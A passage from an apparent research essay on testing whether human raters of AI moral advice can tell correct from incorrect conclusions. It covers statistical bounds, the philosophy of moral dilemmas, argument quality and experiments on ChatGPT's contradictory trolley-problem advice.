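The highest and lowest possible values of precision are always equally far from 50%, because swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" on every dilemma would leave the approvals unchanged but turn a precision of 56% into 44%. A both-sides test can therefore show that raters barely distinguish correct from incorrect conclusions, but not which kind they favour.

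Statisticians who estimate accuracy without an answer key get around this problem by making further assumptions. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, used 290 American criminal trials in which the judges had recorded how they would have decided. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of cases. If both are right with probability *a* and their errors are independent, they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², so *a* is about 87% or about 13%. Spencer chose the higher figure and argued that it probably overstates the juries' accuracy, since judges and juries hear the same evidence and are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

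Other methods combine the answers of several classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. The proofs in Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, assume that the classifiers make independent errors. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used the fact that some categories exclude each other, so if an item is placed in both, at least one of those placements must be wrong. They also assumed that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree. On four real datasets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy.

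Both assumptions are doubtful for moral ratings. Raters often share a culture, and the same fluent writing may persuade them all, so they could agree on a wrong answer. The limits from argument pairs hold even if raters make the same mistakes or do worse than chance, but they give only a range.

### What approval adds to a model's own answers

By design, half the arguments in a both-sides test support incorrect conclusions. When the model isn't assigned a side, it may argue for the correct one much more often. A precision of 56% in the test therefore doesn't mean that 44% of the advice a panel approves in ordinary use is wrong.

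The likelihood ratio, *p*/*q*, is more useful for judging the model's own answers. It is how many times as often raters approve correct arguments as incorrect ones. For a given *S*, it is highest when raters approve every correct argument, so it can't exceed 1/(*S* − 1). For *S* = 1.8, the maximum is 1/0.8, or 1.25.

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 dilemmas, and raters judge its own answers as they judged the assigned arguments. In the best case, they approve all 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, so approval raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to only about 83%. In the worst case, they approve 64 right answers and all 20 wrong ones, and only 76% of approved answers are right.

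The test measures how informative approval is, not how often the model is right. Suppose a model is right with probability *θ*, and raters approve right answers at rate *p* and wrong ones at rate *q*. The approval rate for the model's own answers is then *θp* + (1 − *θ*)*q*, a standard formula that Lee and colleagues apply to automatic judges. With *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, a model that is right 80% of the time gets 96% approval, one that is right half the time gets 90%, and one that is always wrong still gets 80%. Lee and colleagues calculate the model's accuracy from the approval rate as (approval rate − *q*)/(*p* − *q*), but they estimate *p* and *q* from examples with known correct answers, which moral questions lack. When *p* and *q* are close, a small error in either also produces a large error in the result.

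A case with an answer key shows that a judge can be uninformative even when the model it rates is good. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written comments on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had checked the validity of comments from six of the models that wrote them. The judges typically approved more than 96% of the valid comments but also more than 75% of the invalid ones. Even if a judge approved every valid comment and only 75% of the invalid ones, its approval would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.33. About 92.5% of the comments were valid, so that judge's approval would raise the probability that a comment was valid only to about 94%.

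Rejection can be more informative than approval. When *S* is 1.8, raters may be rejecting only incorrect arguments, but the test can't confirm this because they could just as well be rejecting only correct ones. Jain and colleagues could check because they had the experts' verdicts. Their panel of 14 models caught 19.2% of invalid comments by majority vote, but 30.9% when any four models could reject a comment. The second rule still approved 95.5% of valid comments.

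Applying the test to a model's ordinary advice requires assuming that raters approve its unprompted answers at the same rates as its assigned arguments, *p* for correct ones and *q* for incorrect ones. Jain and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call strong, that a judge's error rates stay the same whichever model wrote the comments. A model that hedges its own answers but argues firmly for an assigned side could easily get different ratings for its answers than for its arguments.

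The model's own mistakes may also differ from the other incorrect arguments in the test. Suppose raters approve every correct argument and reject 20 of the 100 incorrect ones, and the model's own answer is wrong on 20 dilemmas. If the rejected arguments come from those same 20 dilemmas, raters will reject all the model's mistakes, and every approved answer will be right. But the 20 rejected arguments might be so obviously bad that the model would never give those answers unprompted. Raters would then approve all its mistakes, and only 80% of the approved answers would be right. The ceiling of 83% applies if the model's mistakes are about as easy to reject as the other incorrect arguments.

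Researchers can partly check whether ratings of assigned arguments carry over to the model's unprompted answers by having the same panel rate both, then comparing arguments and answers that reach the same conclusions. A large difference would show that the ratings don't carry over. Similar ratings would rule out a general effect of the instructions, but wouldn't show which of the model's answers are wrong.

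### If neither conclusion is correct

If the nurse is free to do either, neither conclusion is correct, and other dilemmas in a test may also lack a correct side. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that one cannot tell from logical consistency alone whether a question has a correct answer. The following table shows which limits still hold, where *S* now means the average number of approved arguments per dilemma. The limits that use *S* apply when *S* is above 1.

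| Quantity | Limit from overall approval | Limit from paired results | If some dilemmas have no correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest precision | 1/*S* | (*b*₁ + *b*₂)/(*b*₁ + 2*b*₂) | Both limits hold |
| Lowest precision | (*S* − 1)/*S* | *b*₂/(*b*₁ + 2*b*₂) | Neither holds, and precision could be zero |
| Highest discrimination | 2 − *S* | *b*₁ | Only the first holds |
| Highest likelihood ratio | 1/(*S* − 1) | (*b*₁ + *b*₂)/*b*₂ | Only the first holds |

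The ceilings on precision hold because no dilemma has more than one correct side. If a share *n* of dilemmas have no correct side, discrimination equals (2*p* − *S*)/(1 + *n*), which still can't exceed 2 − *S*.

If some dilemmas have no correct side, the paired limits on discrimination and the likelihood ratio fail, because rejecting both arguments may be the right response. In the earlier example, raters rejected both sides of 30 dilemmas out of 100. If those 30 were the only ones with no correct side, the raters might have approved all 70 correct arguments and only 50 of the 130 incorrect ones. Discrimination would then be about 62 points instead of 20. Precision would still be 58%, so its ceiling would hold. All the ceilings assume that no dilemma has two acceptable conclusions.

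### Thresholds and sampling error

The limits on precision depend on how approval is defined. With a lenient threshold, raters approve most arguments, *S* is close to 2, and the limits are tight. With a strict threshold, *S* may fall below 1, and then any precision is consistent with the overall approval rate. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 in the nurse's dilemma eliminated both approvals, but it didn't make the raters any better at telling the conclusions apart.

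Researchers can show how much the threshold matters by reporting results at several thresholds, while treating the result at the one they fixed in advance as the main result. Fluri and colleagues did this with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. They rotated or mirrored 200,000 positions in ways that should not affect the outcome, and compared the program's evaluations before and after the change on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, by more than 0.25 in 0.6%, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

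Chance can also affect each panel's verdict. If 60% of all potential raters would approve the case for silence, about a quarter of randomly chosen panels of 20 would fail to give it a majority. Ratings of difficult material can be unstable in other ways. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave different annotators the same two answers in opposite orders and found high rates of inconsistency when the answers were complex.

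The choice of dilemmas adds more uncertainty. Suppose a panel approves both arguments on 40 of 50 dilemmas, a both-approved rate of 80%. A common method for calculating a 95% confidence interval, which Lee and colleagues adapt for automatic judges, adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the counts. This gives 42 out of 54, or 78%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 54), or about 11 points. The interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

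If the panel approved exactly one argument on each of the other ten dilemmas, *S* is 1.8. For a model that is right 80% of the time, approval raises that figure to at most 83%, as before. If the true both-approved rate is 67% and the panel always approves at least one argument, the ceiling rises to 86%. If the true rate is 89%, it falls to 82%. Fifty dilemmas are therefore enough to show that approval adds little for such a model, provided they are a random sample of the dilemmas that matter. Spencer warned that his jury estimates applied only to the trials he studied, because those trials were not a random sample. The same limit applies to a test built from dilemmas that happened to be easy to find.

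## When approving both sides is not a mistake

The limits on precision treat at least one approval in every both-approved pair as an error. Raters who approved both the case for reporting the medication error and the case for keeping quiet might dispute that. They could say that the nurse may do either, that they were rating the arguments rather than the conclusions, or that they give almost everything a 5. None of these replies makes their approval a better guide to what the nurse should do, but each would mean that persuasive writing hadn't misled them. Researchers can test each reply by changing the questions or the arguments.

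### Either choice may be acceptable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* distinguishes ordinary moral conflicts from genuine dilemmas, in which a person ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither duty outweighs the other. Plato's example of someone who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind is only a conflict, because preventing harm clearly matters more than returning what one borrowed. Jean-Paul Sartre described a harder case, in which a student had to choose between fighting the Germans to avenge his brother and staying with his mother, who had no other comfort in life.

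The philosopher W. D. Ross argued that we have several basic duties and that no fixed ranking of them can settle such conflicts. Preventing harm outweighs returning the weapon, but an important promise can outweigh a mild harm. This form of pluralism fits the nurse's situation well. She made a serious promise, the patient came to no harm, and the risk to later patients is uncertain. Two raters could weigh these facts differently without either overlooking anything.

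If the two duties are equally strong, many philosophers say that the nurse has to fulfil only one of them. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, argues that the only obligation in an insoluble conflict is to satisfy one duty or the other. Similarly, if a rescuer can save either of two drowning people but not both, few would say that she does wrong by saving only one. On this view, the nurse may either report or keep quiet, so a rater who takes "Is this advice correct?" to mean "Would she be acting acceptably if she followed it?" is right to approve both pieces of advice.

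Other philosophers believe that genuine dilemmas exist, and that the nurse ought to report the error and also ought to keep her promise. Whether they can approve both arguments depends on how the conclusions are worded. Keeping the promise requires not reporting. If a duty to do something implies a duty to do whatever it requires, the nurse also ought not to report, so the same act is both required and forbidden. Even most believers in dilemmas find that unacceptable, and a common response is to deny that duties carry over in this way. They can then accept "she ought to report" together with "she ought to keep her promise", but not together with "she ought not to report". This is another reason to use "ought" and "ought not" in a both-sides test.

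Researchers can find out whether raters think both options are acceptable by asking which one is required. After reading an argument, raters could choose from five answers: the nurse must report, she must keep quiet, either is acceptable, she does wrong whichever she chooses, or they can't tell. The fourth answer allows for what Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, calls prohibition dilemmas, in which no available action is permissible. The fifth is needed to distinguish raters who don't know which duty prevails from those who think neither does.

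If most raters choose "either is acceptable" whichever argument they read, their approval of both is consistent, although it doesn't support the model's choice of one side over the other. But suppose 70% of those who read the case for reporting say she must report, and 65% of those who read the case for silence say she must keep quiet. If the two groups are comparable, at least 35% of people would give incompatible answers depending on which argument they read, and the permissibility of both options can't explain that.

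Another check is to use cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as the colleague who steals painkillers. If raters also approve a well-written argument for keeping quiet about the theft, they aren't just being tolerant about hard cases. If they reject it, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can reject a conclusion they already know is wrong without assessing the argument. They may still be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one when they have no firm opinion, which is when they are most likely to want advice.

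### Reasonable people may reach different answers

Raters who disagree about a conclusion may all be reasonable, even if only one conclusion is correct. Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can sometimes make more than one attitude to a claim rational. The philosopher Gideon Rosen made this view plausible with the example of a divided jury, where the split does not by itself show that any juror is unreasonable. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* defends the uniqueness thesis, which says that the same evidence never makes more than one attitude to a claim rational.

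When separate groups rate the two arguments, their approval can be reasonable even if permissivism is false. One group has read only the case for reporting and the other only the case for silence, so each may be responding sensibly to different evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and reads one good argument may also be reasonable to approve of it.

But permissivism concerns what people can reasonably believe, not what is true. If the nurse ought to report the error, a rater who reasonably concludes that she ought not to is still wrong. So the defence shows that the raters were not careless, but it does not make their approval better evidence. It also does not excuse a rater who sees both arguments together and says that both conclusions are correct, because no one can reasonably believe two claims that they recognise as incompatible.

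Researchers can ask raters whether someone who reached the opposite conclusion would be making a mistake. A rater who approves the argument for reporting but answers "no" may think that either option is acceptable, or that the question is too hard for anyone to be confident. Researchers can distinguish these views by then asking whether there is a right answer that people might reasonably miss.

### Raters may be marking the argument

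In a moot court, law students argue assigned sides of an invented case, and a judge marks how well they argue. The judge can give both students top marks without deciding who should win. Raters may likewise approve moral arguments for both sides without deciding which side is right, especially if the question on the form is how good the advice is.

A rater could be scoring many things besides an argument's conclusion. In 2017, Wachsmuth and colleagues divided overall argument quality into three main dimensions and eleven narrower ones, drawing on theories going back to Aristotle. The table follows the definitions in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) and *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025).

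| Dimension | Main question | Narrower qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (cogency) | Do the premises give enough reason to accept the conclusion? | Whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient |
| Rhetoric (effectiveness) | Does the argument persuade its audience, or strengthen their agreement? | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate tone, arrangement |
| Dialectic (reasonableness) | Does the argument help to resolve the disagreement in a way its audience can accept? | Whether it is acceptable to raise, relevant to a resolution, and answers foreseeable objections |

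These dimensions don't measure whether the conclusion is true. Both arguments about the nurse can be clear, well arranged and suited to their readers, so both can score highly for rhetoric. Both can also do well on logic, because the danger to the next patient is a relevant reason to report and the risk that staff will start hiding mistakes is a relevant reason not to. Each reason might be enough if the other didn't exist.

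High marks for both arguments are hardest to justify on dialectic, because a fully reasonable argument adequately rebuts the likely objections. If the case for silence adequately rebuts the worry about patient safety, the case for reporting loses its main support. A rater who says that each argument adequately rebuts the other has probably not compared them.

People also find these qualities hard to judge. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), three experts scored the arguments among 320 posts from online debates on all 15 dimensions, using a scale from 1 to 3. Their agreement ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts had devised the scheme themselves, so untrained raters are unlikely to agree more closely. Raters who give a general mark for quality may also give extra weight to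 rhetoric. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) describes a comparison on 100 arguments in which one set of quality ratings correlated most strongly with effectiveness.

The remedy is to ask separate questions about the conclusion and the argument, as on the form for the nurse's dilemma. If raters call both arguments well made but only one conclusion correct, they are distinguishing quality from correctness, and the correctness ratings are the ones to use. If they also call both conclusions correct, they can't say they were rating only the advocacy. But a rater who has just praised an argument may feel obliged to accept its conclusion. Researchers can check for this by asking some raters only about the conclusion and comparing their answers with the others'.

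### Raters may approve almost anything

Survey researchers call a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content "acquiescence". Paid raters have some reason to acquiesce, since a rating of 5 out of 7 takes little thought and offends nobody. Other raters may defer to the source because they assume a capable AI system or an ethicist probably knows best. Both kinds of rater would approve a pair of arguments whether they were well written or bad.

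Deliberately poor arguments can reveal this. *The Development of an Instagram Reel-Based Bystander Intervention Message Among College Students* used control messages for a similar purpose. Students rated nine messages encouraging them to step in when someone was at risk, along with three control messages, on a scale from 1 to 5. The nine real messages averaged between 3.19 and 3.94. Two control messages averaged 2.77 and 2.85, but the third averaged 3.26, higher than the weakest real message. The researchers counted a message as accepted if it scored above the midpoint of 3, so the students accepted every real message and one of the controls. Without the controls, the real messages' scores would have looked more impressive.

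Researchers must be able to state in advance why an argument is poor. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe recommends defining differences between messages by their features, not by their effects on an audience. If researchers call an argument poor because raters disliked it in a trial run, they should expect other raters to dislike it too. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) questions whether the "strong" and "weak" arguments in the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo's persuasion experiments really differ in the quality of their reasoning. An argument can also seem weak because it promises something nobody much wants.

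For the nurse, a poor case for silence might read as follows:

> The nurse should not report the error. Tablets are usually small, and the hospital buys them in bulk from several suppliers. Her colleague has worked on the ward since spring and gets on well with the porters. Reporting forms have changed twice in recent years, and staff still discuss the old ones. She should therefore keep her promise and carry on with her shift.

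This version is grammatical and has the same length and conclusion as the original, but none of its premises supports the conclusion. If raters approve it about as often as the original, their approval depends little on the reasons. Changing the stated author can then help to separate deference from acquiescence. Raters who defer to AI should become stricter when they think that a stranger wrote the advice, as people did when Krügel and colleagues attributed ChatGPT's advice to an unnamed moral adviser, while raters who acquiesce should stay generous. Researchers can also ask half the raters whether the advice is wrong instead of whether it is correct. People who tend to agree with any statement will say "yes" to either question.

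### Varying both the side and the skill

Approval of both sides doesn't show that ratings depend on persuasiveness. To show that, researchers would need evidence that less persuasive arguments get lower ratings. A test in which both arguments are polished can't provide this evidence, because it varies the conclusion but not the skill of the writing.

A two-by-two design varies both the side argued and the skill of the argument. The model writes one skilled and one clumsy argument for reporting, and one of each for silence. Each rater reads one of the four, chosen at random, and rates on a scale from 1 to 7 whether its advice is correct. The invented averages below show three possible results.

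| Pattern | Reporting, skilled | Reporting, clumsy | Silence, skilled | Silence, clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings follow the side | 5.8 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Ratings follow skill | 5.8 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Ratings follow neither | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

The effect of the side is the average rating of the two reporting arguments minus that of the two silence arguments. The effect of skill is the average rating of the skilled arguments minus that of the clumsy ones. The side and skill effects are 2.9 and 0.2 points when ratings follow the side, 0.2 and 2.7 when they follow skill, and both 0.1 when they follow neither. An ordinary both-sides test contains only the skilled arguments. It would produce averages of 5.8 and 5.6 if ratings followed skill, and 5.7 and 5.6 if raters approved almost everything, so its results wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

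Real results may fall between these patterns. Suppose the four averages, in the same order, are 5.9, 5.5, 5.4 and 2.8. Skill then adds 0.4 points to the case for reporting but 2.6 to the case for silence. These raters have an opinion about the nurse. They reject the opposite view when it is argued clumsily, but rate it almost as highly as their own when it is argued well. Neither overall effect would show this, so researchers should also compare the effect of skill on each side.

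The meaning of the result depends on how the clumsy arguments differ from the skilled ones. If the clumsy arguments give worse reasons, it is sensible for raters to score them lower, and the lower scores aren't evidence that style misled anyone. To test whether style affects ratings, researchers should keep the reasons the same and change only rhetorical features, such as clarity and arrangement. They could add a third version that is as polished as the skilled one but gives worse reasons. If better reasons raise approval by the same amount on both sides, raters are paying attention to the reasoning, but their approval still doesn't show which side is right.

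In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) found a practical way to vary the skill of an argument without changing its conclusion. Nine language models each chose the better of two arguments on a disputed topic and explained why. The researchers kept only the pairs on which every model chose the same argument, and human raters then judged which explanations were more persuasive. An explanation scored one point for each rival it beat and half a point for a tie. Llama2-70B-chat, an openly available model from Meta, averaged 7.00, compared with 5.72 for GPT-4 and 2.28 for a smaller Llama model. Explaining why the other argument was worse added more to an explanation's persuasiveness than any other feature. Prompting a model to include such features also improved its score, so researchers could use the same model to write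 both skilled and clumsy versions.

A study may need more than the 20 raters per argument in the nurse example. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed many kinds of variation in persuasive messages in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* and found a typical correlation with persuasion of only about 0.10. With two equal groups, that is a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. A study would need roughly 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. They also found that the version that worked better on average did not reliably work better in a new case. Deliberately clumsy arguments should produce larger differences than ordinary choices of wording, but finding no difference with a small panel would still be very weak evidence that none exists.

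### Rated and actual persuasiveness

As a shortcut, researchers might ask people which arguments are persuasive and treat the answers as a measure of skill. Some evidence supports this. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude to what it recommended.

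O'Keefe objects that this correlation compares people when the question is about messages. He illustrates this with invented scores. Five people rate message A at 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 for persuasiveness, and then score 85, 75, 65, 55 and 45 on a measure of its effect on them. Five others rate message B at 85, 75, 65, 55 and 45, and score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. Across all ten people, ratings and effects correlate at 0.94. But message A has a higher average rating than message B (70 against 65) and a smaller average effect (65 against 70), so anyone who chose between them by rating would choose the less effective one.

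Ratings also do poorly at predicting the effects of real messages. When O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages, the message that people rated as more persuasive was more effective in only 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than guessing. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' rank by rating and their rank by effect was about −0.05. He suggests that ratings may reflect the readers more than the messages. Smokers who already plan to quit find anti-smoking advertisements convincing and later try to quit, even if the advertisements had no influence on them. Similarly, people who lean towards reporting the error may call the case for reporting persuasive because it agrees with them.

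Expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that political campaign workers were no better than the public at predicting the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* adds that neither group did much better than chance. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a set of experiments from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, tested four messages from pretests in which several were rated more persuasive than a control message. None of the four consistently strengthened people's intentions to follow the guidelines more than a standard public health message did.

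*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites a trial by Ma and colleagues as an answer to the critics. In it, 1,514 American adolescents watched either advertisements against vaping or neutral videos about it. The advertisements got higher ratings at the start, and those who had watched them were less open to vaping three weeks later. However, advertisements about damage to health got higher ratings than those about addiction, but the viewers of the two kinds did not differ significantly in their openness to vaping at the end. The ratings distinguished real advertisements from neutral videos, which is easier than ranking two competent messages.

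The wording of the question also mattered. Adolescents' answers about how an advertisement affected them, such as how much it discouraged them from vaping, predicted their later openness to vaping better than their answers about whether it was informative, convincing or powerful. But that comparison has the weakness O'Keefe identified, because adolescents already wary of vaping may have reported stronger effects.

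A two-by-two study should therefore measure attitude change as well as ratings. If skilled arguments get higher correctness ratings and also change attitudes more, that is good evidence that raters are rewarding persuasiveness. If they get higher ratings but don't change attitudes more, raters are rewarding something else, perhaps polish or apparent expertise. Krügel and colleagues' results fit the second pattern, since adding an argument to ChatGPT's advice made the advice seem more plausible but didn't detectably increase its influence.

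### Approving only one side can reflect a shared opinion

A panel that approves only the case for reporting has passed the both-sides test, since it doesn't accept whatever the model argues. The raters' agreement may also be some evidence for their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes in its discussion of disagreement that you should usually become more confident of a belief when you learn that many people at least as well placed as you share it. But the raters may all have held their opinion before they read anything, and for the same reason, such as working in hospitals that teach staff to report every error. In that case, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

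An invented example shows how far prior opinion could determine the result. Suppose that among people who already think the nurse should report, 85% approve the case for reporting and 20% approve the case for silence. Among people who think she should keep quiet, the figures are 25% and 80%. If four-fifths of a panel start out in favour of reporting, 73% of raters approve the case for reporting and 32% approve the case for silence, so by majority vote the panel approves only the case for reporting. If four-fifths start out in favour of silence, the figures are 37% and 68%, and the panel approves only the case for silence. Both panels pass the test because each approves only one side, but they read the same arguments and can't both be right about the nurse.

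The two-by-two design doesn't remove this problem. Raters who defend their existing opinion will rate arguments according to which side they support, and so would careful judges who could see which conclusion was correct. For example, a panel of eighteenth-century slave owners would probably have rejected even the best argument for abolition and approved clumsy ones for slavery.

Researchers who ask raters for their own view before showing them the arguments can analyse the ratings separately for each starting opinion. If approval follows those opinions, the panel has added little to an opinion poll. It would be more interesting if people who began on opposite sides approved the same argument and rejected the other. Prior opinion couldn't easily explain that, but raters might still have preferred the argument because its reasons were easier to put into words, or because an injured patient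 is easier to picture than a ward where nobody admits mistakes.

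## How lay people and ethicists respond to opposite moral arguments

Experiments in which people read AI advice for incompatible conclusions on the same dilemma, as in a both-sides test, suggest that many people can be moved from the opinions they started with. If raters simply defended those opinions, a panel would reach the same verdict whichever side the model argued. Most of these experiments measured attitude change, though, and participants were not asked whether each argument was correct.

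### Contradictory advice from ChatGPT

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times, in different words, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), they showed three answers of each kind to 1,851 US residents. Each person read one answer, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser, alongside either the footbridge dilemma or the switch dilemma, in which diverting a runaway trolley would kill one person instead of five. The study had 24 conditions, combining two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two sources and three versions of each answer.

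In both dilemmas, people who read advice for the sacrifice were more likely to call it right than people who read advice against it. In the footbridge case, the majority verdict changed with the advice. Knowing that a chatbot had written the advice made little difference. The effect in the footbridge case seemed somewhat larger when people thought a moral adviser had written the advice, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

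The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 participants. After giving their judgment, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about who had advised them and which way the advice went. The researchers dropped the 59% who got either question wrong. They had registered this rule in advance, so they didn't choose it to suit the results. But it can still distort the comparison, because someone who agreed with the advice may remember its direction better than someone who rejected it.

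An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 40% of people think pushing the stranger is right, and no advice changes anyone's mind. Suppose people also correctly recall advice they agree with 60% of the time, but advice they disagree with only 30% of the time. Of every 100 people who read advice to push, 24 supporters and 18 opponents of pushing would pass the check, so 57% of those who remained would support pushing. Of every 100 who read advice not to push, 12 supporters and 36 opponents would pass, so only 25% of those who remained would support it. The advice would seem to have shifted opinion by 32 percentage points, although it had changed no one's mind. In this example 45% of people pass the check, close to the 41% who passed in the experiment.

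There is no evidence that this happened, and many of the people who failed may not have read the advice. Opposite advice also moved judgments in opposite directions in later experiments that excluded far fewer people, so the basic finding is probably sound. The size of the effect in 2023 is much less certain. Researchers running a both-sides test can avoid the problem by checking attention before raters see the argument and keeping everyone who passes.

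Krügel and colleagues also asked people whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. People estimated that only 67% of the other participants would have done the same. Some people were probably mistaking the advice for their own view, because the judgments they said they would have made depended on which advice they had read. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have started with similar opinions. (The same exclusions apply to this result.) A both-sides test therefore shouldn't rely on asking raters whether an argument influenced them.

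This experiment relied on contradictory answers from an early chatbot, and newer models can be more consistent. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put each dilemma 1,000 times to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, which OpenAI designed to reason longer before answering. In the switch dilemma, 41.5% of GPT-4o's answers were yes to pulling the lever and 30.7% were no, while 99.2% of o1-mini's were yes. In the footbridge dilemma, none of GPT-4o's answers recommended pushing, while 40.1% of o1-mini's did and another 33.1% were refusals to answer. The study used only one wording for each dilemma, so other wordings might produce different figures.

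The answer changed between two models released four months apart, and even a stable answer would not necessarily be correct. Suppose a developer validates the older model's advice against pushing by showing that people approve of it. If people would approve equally of advice to push, the newer model could pass the same check while giving the opposite advice.

### Decisions that advice did not change

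The 2023 experiment had no group that judged the dilemmas without advice, so it couldn't show whether both kinds of advice had an effect or only one. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added such a group. First, 111 people in Japan made four decisions without advice. Then 1,814 others each made one of the decisions after reading a recommendation. GPT-4 wrote the recommendations, and Ikeda attributed them to either ChatGPT or an expert.

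| Decision | Answers without advice | Effect of opposite advice |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley with a switch | 50.5% said it was right | Answers moved towards the advice in both directions |
| Push the person off the footbridge | 22.5% said it was right | No detectable effect |
| Take 90,000 yen now or 100,000 yen in a year | 50.5% took the money now | Answers moved towards the advice, except when ChatGPT recommended taking the money now |
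| Choose a male surgeon with 20 years' experience or a female surgeon with 30 | 21.6% chose the man | Advice to choose the man moved answers, but advice to choose the woman did little |

Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not change decisions driven by negative emotions, such as revulsion at pushing someone to their death. A simpler explanation for the surgeons is that more than three-quarters of people already chose the woman, so advice to choose her could persuade few others. But that can't explain the footbridge result, because advice to push could have changed the minds of the large majority who opposed pushing. The comparison with unadvised people is also imperfect, since that group was small and answered all four questions in a separate survey.

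Ikeda tried to make the opposing recommendations equally persuasive. Eight university students rated 24 candidate texts from 1 to 10, and Ikeda chose texts with similar scores, averaging 8.2. The two footbridge texts therefore seemed highly persuasive to the students, but they had no detectable effect on the participants. Eight students are too few to match the texts precisely, but even a large panel might not have predicted the outcome, because O'Keefe found that such ratings poorly predict a message's effects.

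People who find decisions difficult and worry about getting them wrong were more likely to change their answers, while trust in AI made no detectable difference. However, Ikeda identified changes by asking participants what they would have chosen without the advice, and the 2023 experiment suggests that people answer this question inaccurately.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, also conducted in Japan, suggests that arguments can change Japanese participants' judgments about the footbridge dilemma. Its 130 participants judged the switch and footbridge dilemmas on a six-point scale before and after reading a GPT-4o counterargument aloud. On the switch dilemma, 32% moved from one half of the scale to the other, and 37% did on the footbridge dilemma. The study's counterarguments were longer than a typical recommendation and raised objections from five perspectives, and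 an experimenter was in the room. Either difference might explain why these participants changed their judgments when Ikeda's did not.

Reversals on this scale would be enough to change a panel's majority verdict. Before reading any arguments, 65% of participants thought it appropriate to use the switch. Suppose that about a third of people on each side change their minds after reading a counterargument, and that nobody is moved by an argument for their own view. Support would then rise to 76% in a group that read the case for using the switch and fall to 44% in a group that read the case against. In the footbridge dilemma, support would go from 27% to 54% after the case in favor and to 17% after the case against. These are projections, because each participant read only an argument against their own view and the study reports a single reversal rate for both sides.

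The true effect of the arguments may be smaller. No group answered twice without reading a counterargument, so some of these people might have changed their answers anyway. A move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" also counted as a reversal, though it was only one step on the scale.

The study compared 56 people aged 19 to 28 with 74 people aged 65 to 83. In the switch dilemma, 39% of the older group and 23% of the younger group reversed their judgment. In the footbridge dilemma, 41% of the older group and 32% of the younger group did. The age difference was not statistically significant across both dilemmas combined, but the older group's ratings shifted significantly more in the switch dilemma. Age was also confounded with experience, because 84% of the younger participants had used a language model before, compared with only 12% of the older ones.

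In both dilemmas, people who had found the choice difficult were more likely to reverse their judgment. In the switch dilemma, so were people with little confidence in their first answer. Neither trust in AI nor experience with it predicted reversals. A both-sides test should therefore record raters' confidence as well as their opinion before they read the argument, since uncertain raters may be the ones who approve whatever they are shown. They may also be the people most likely to ask a chatbot for advice.

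### Everyday dilemmas and longer conversations

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used ordinary conflicts between self-interest and concern for others. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. It appealed to trust and integrity when arguing for keeping the agreement. When arguing for breaking it, it described the online sale as a fair opportunity that the uncle would probably understand.

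This study comes closer than the trolley experiments to a both-sides test, because participants also rated the advice. In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read advice on six dilemmas, either all altruistic or all selfish. They marked what should be done on a 100-point scale, and those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. They then rated how good the advice was, and the altruistic advice averaged 78.9 out of 100, compared with 39.2 for the selfish advice.

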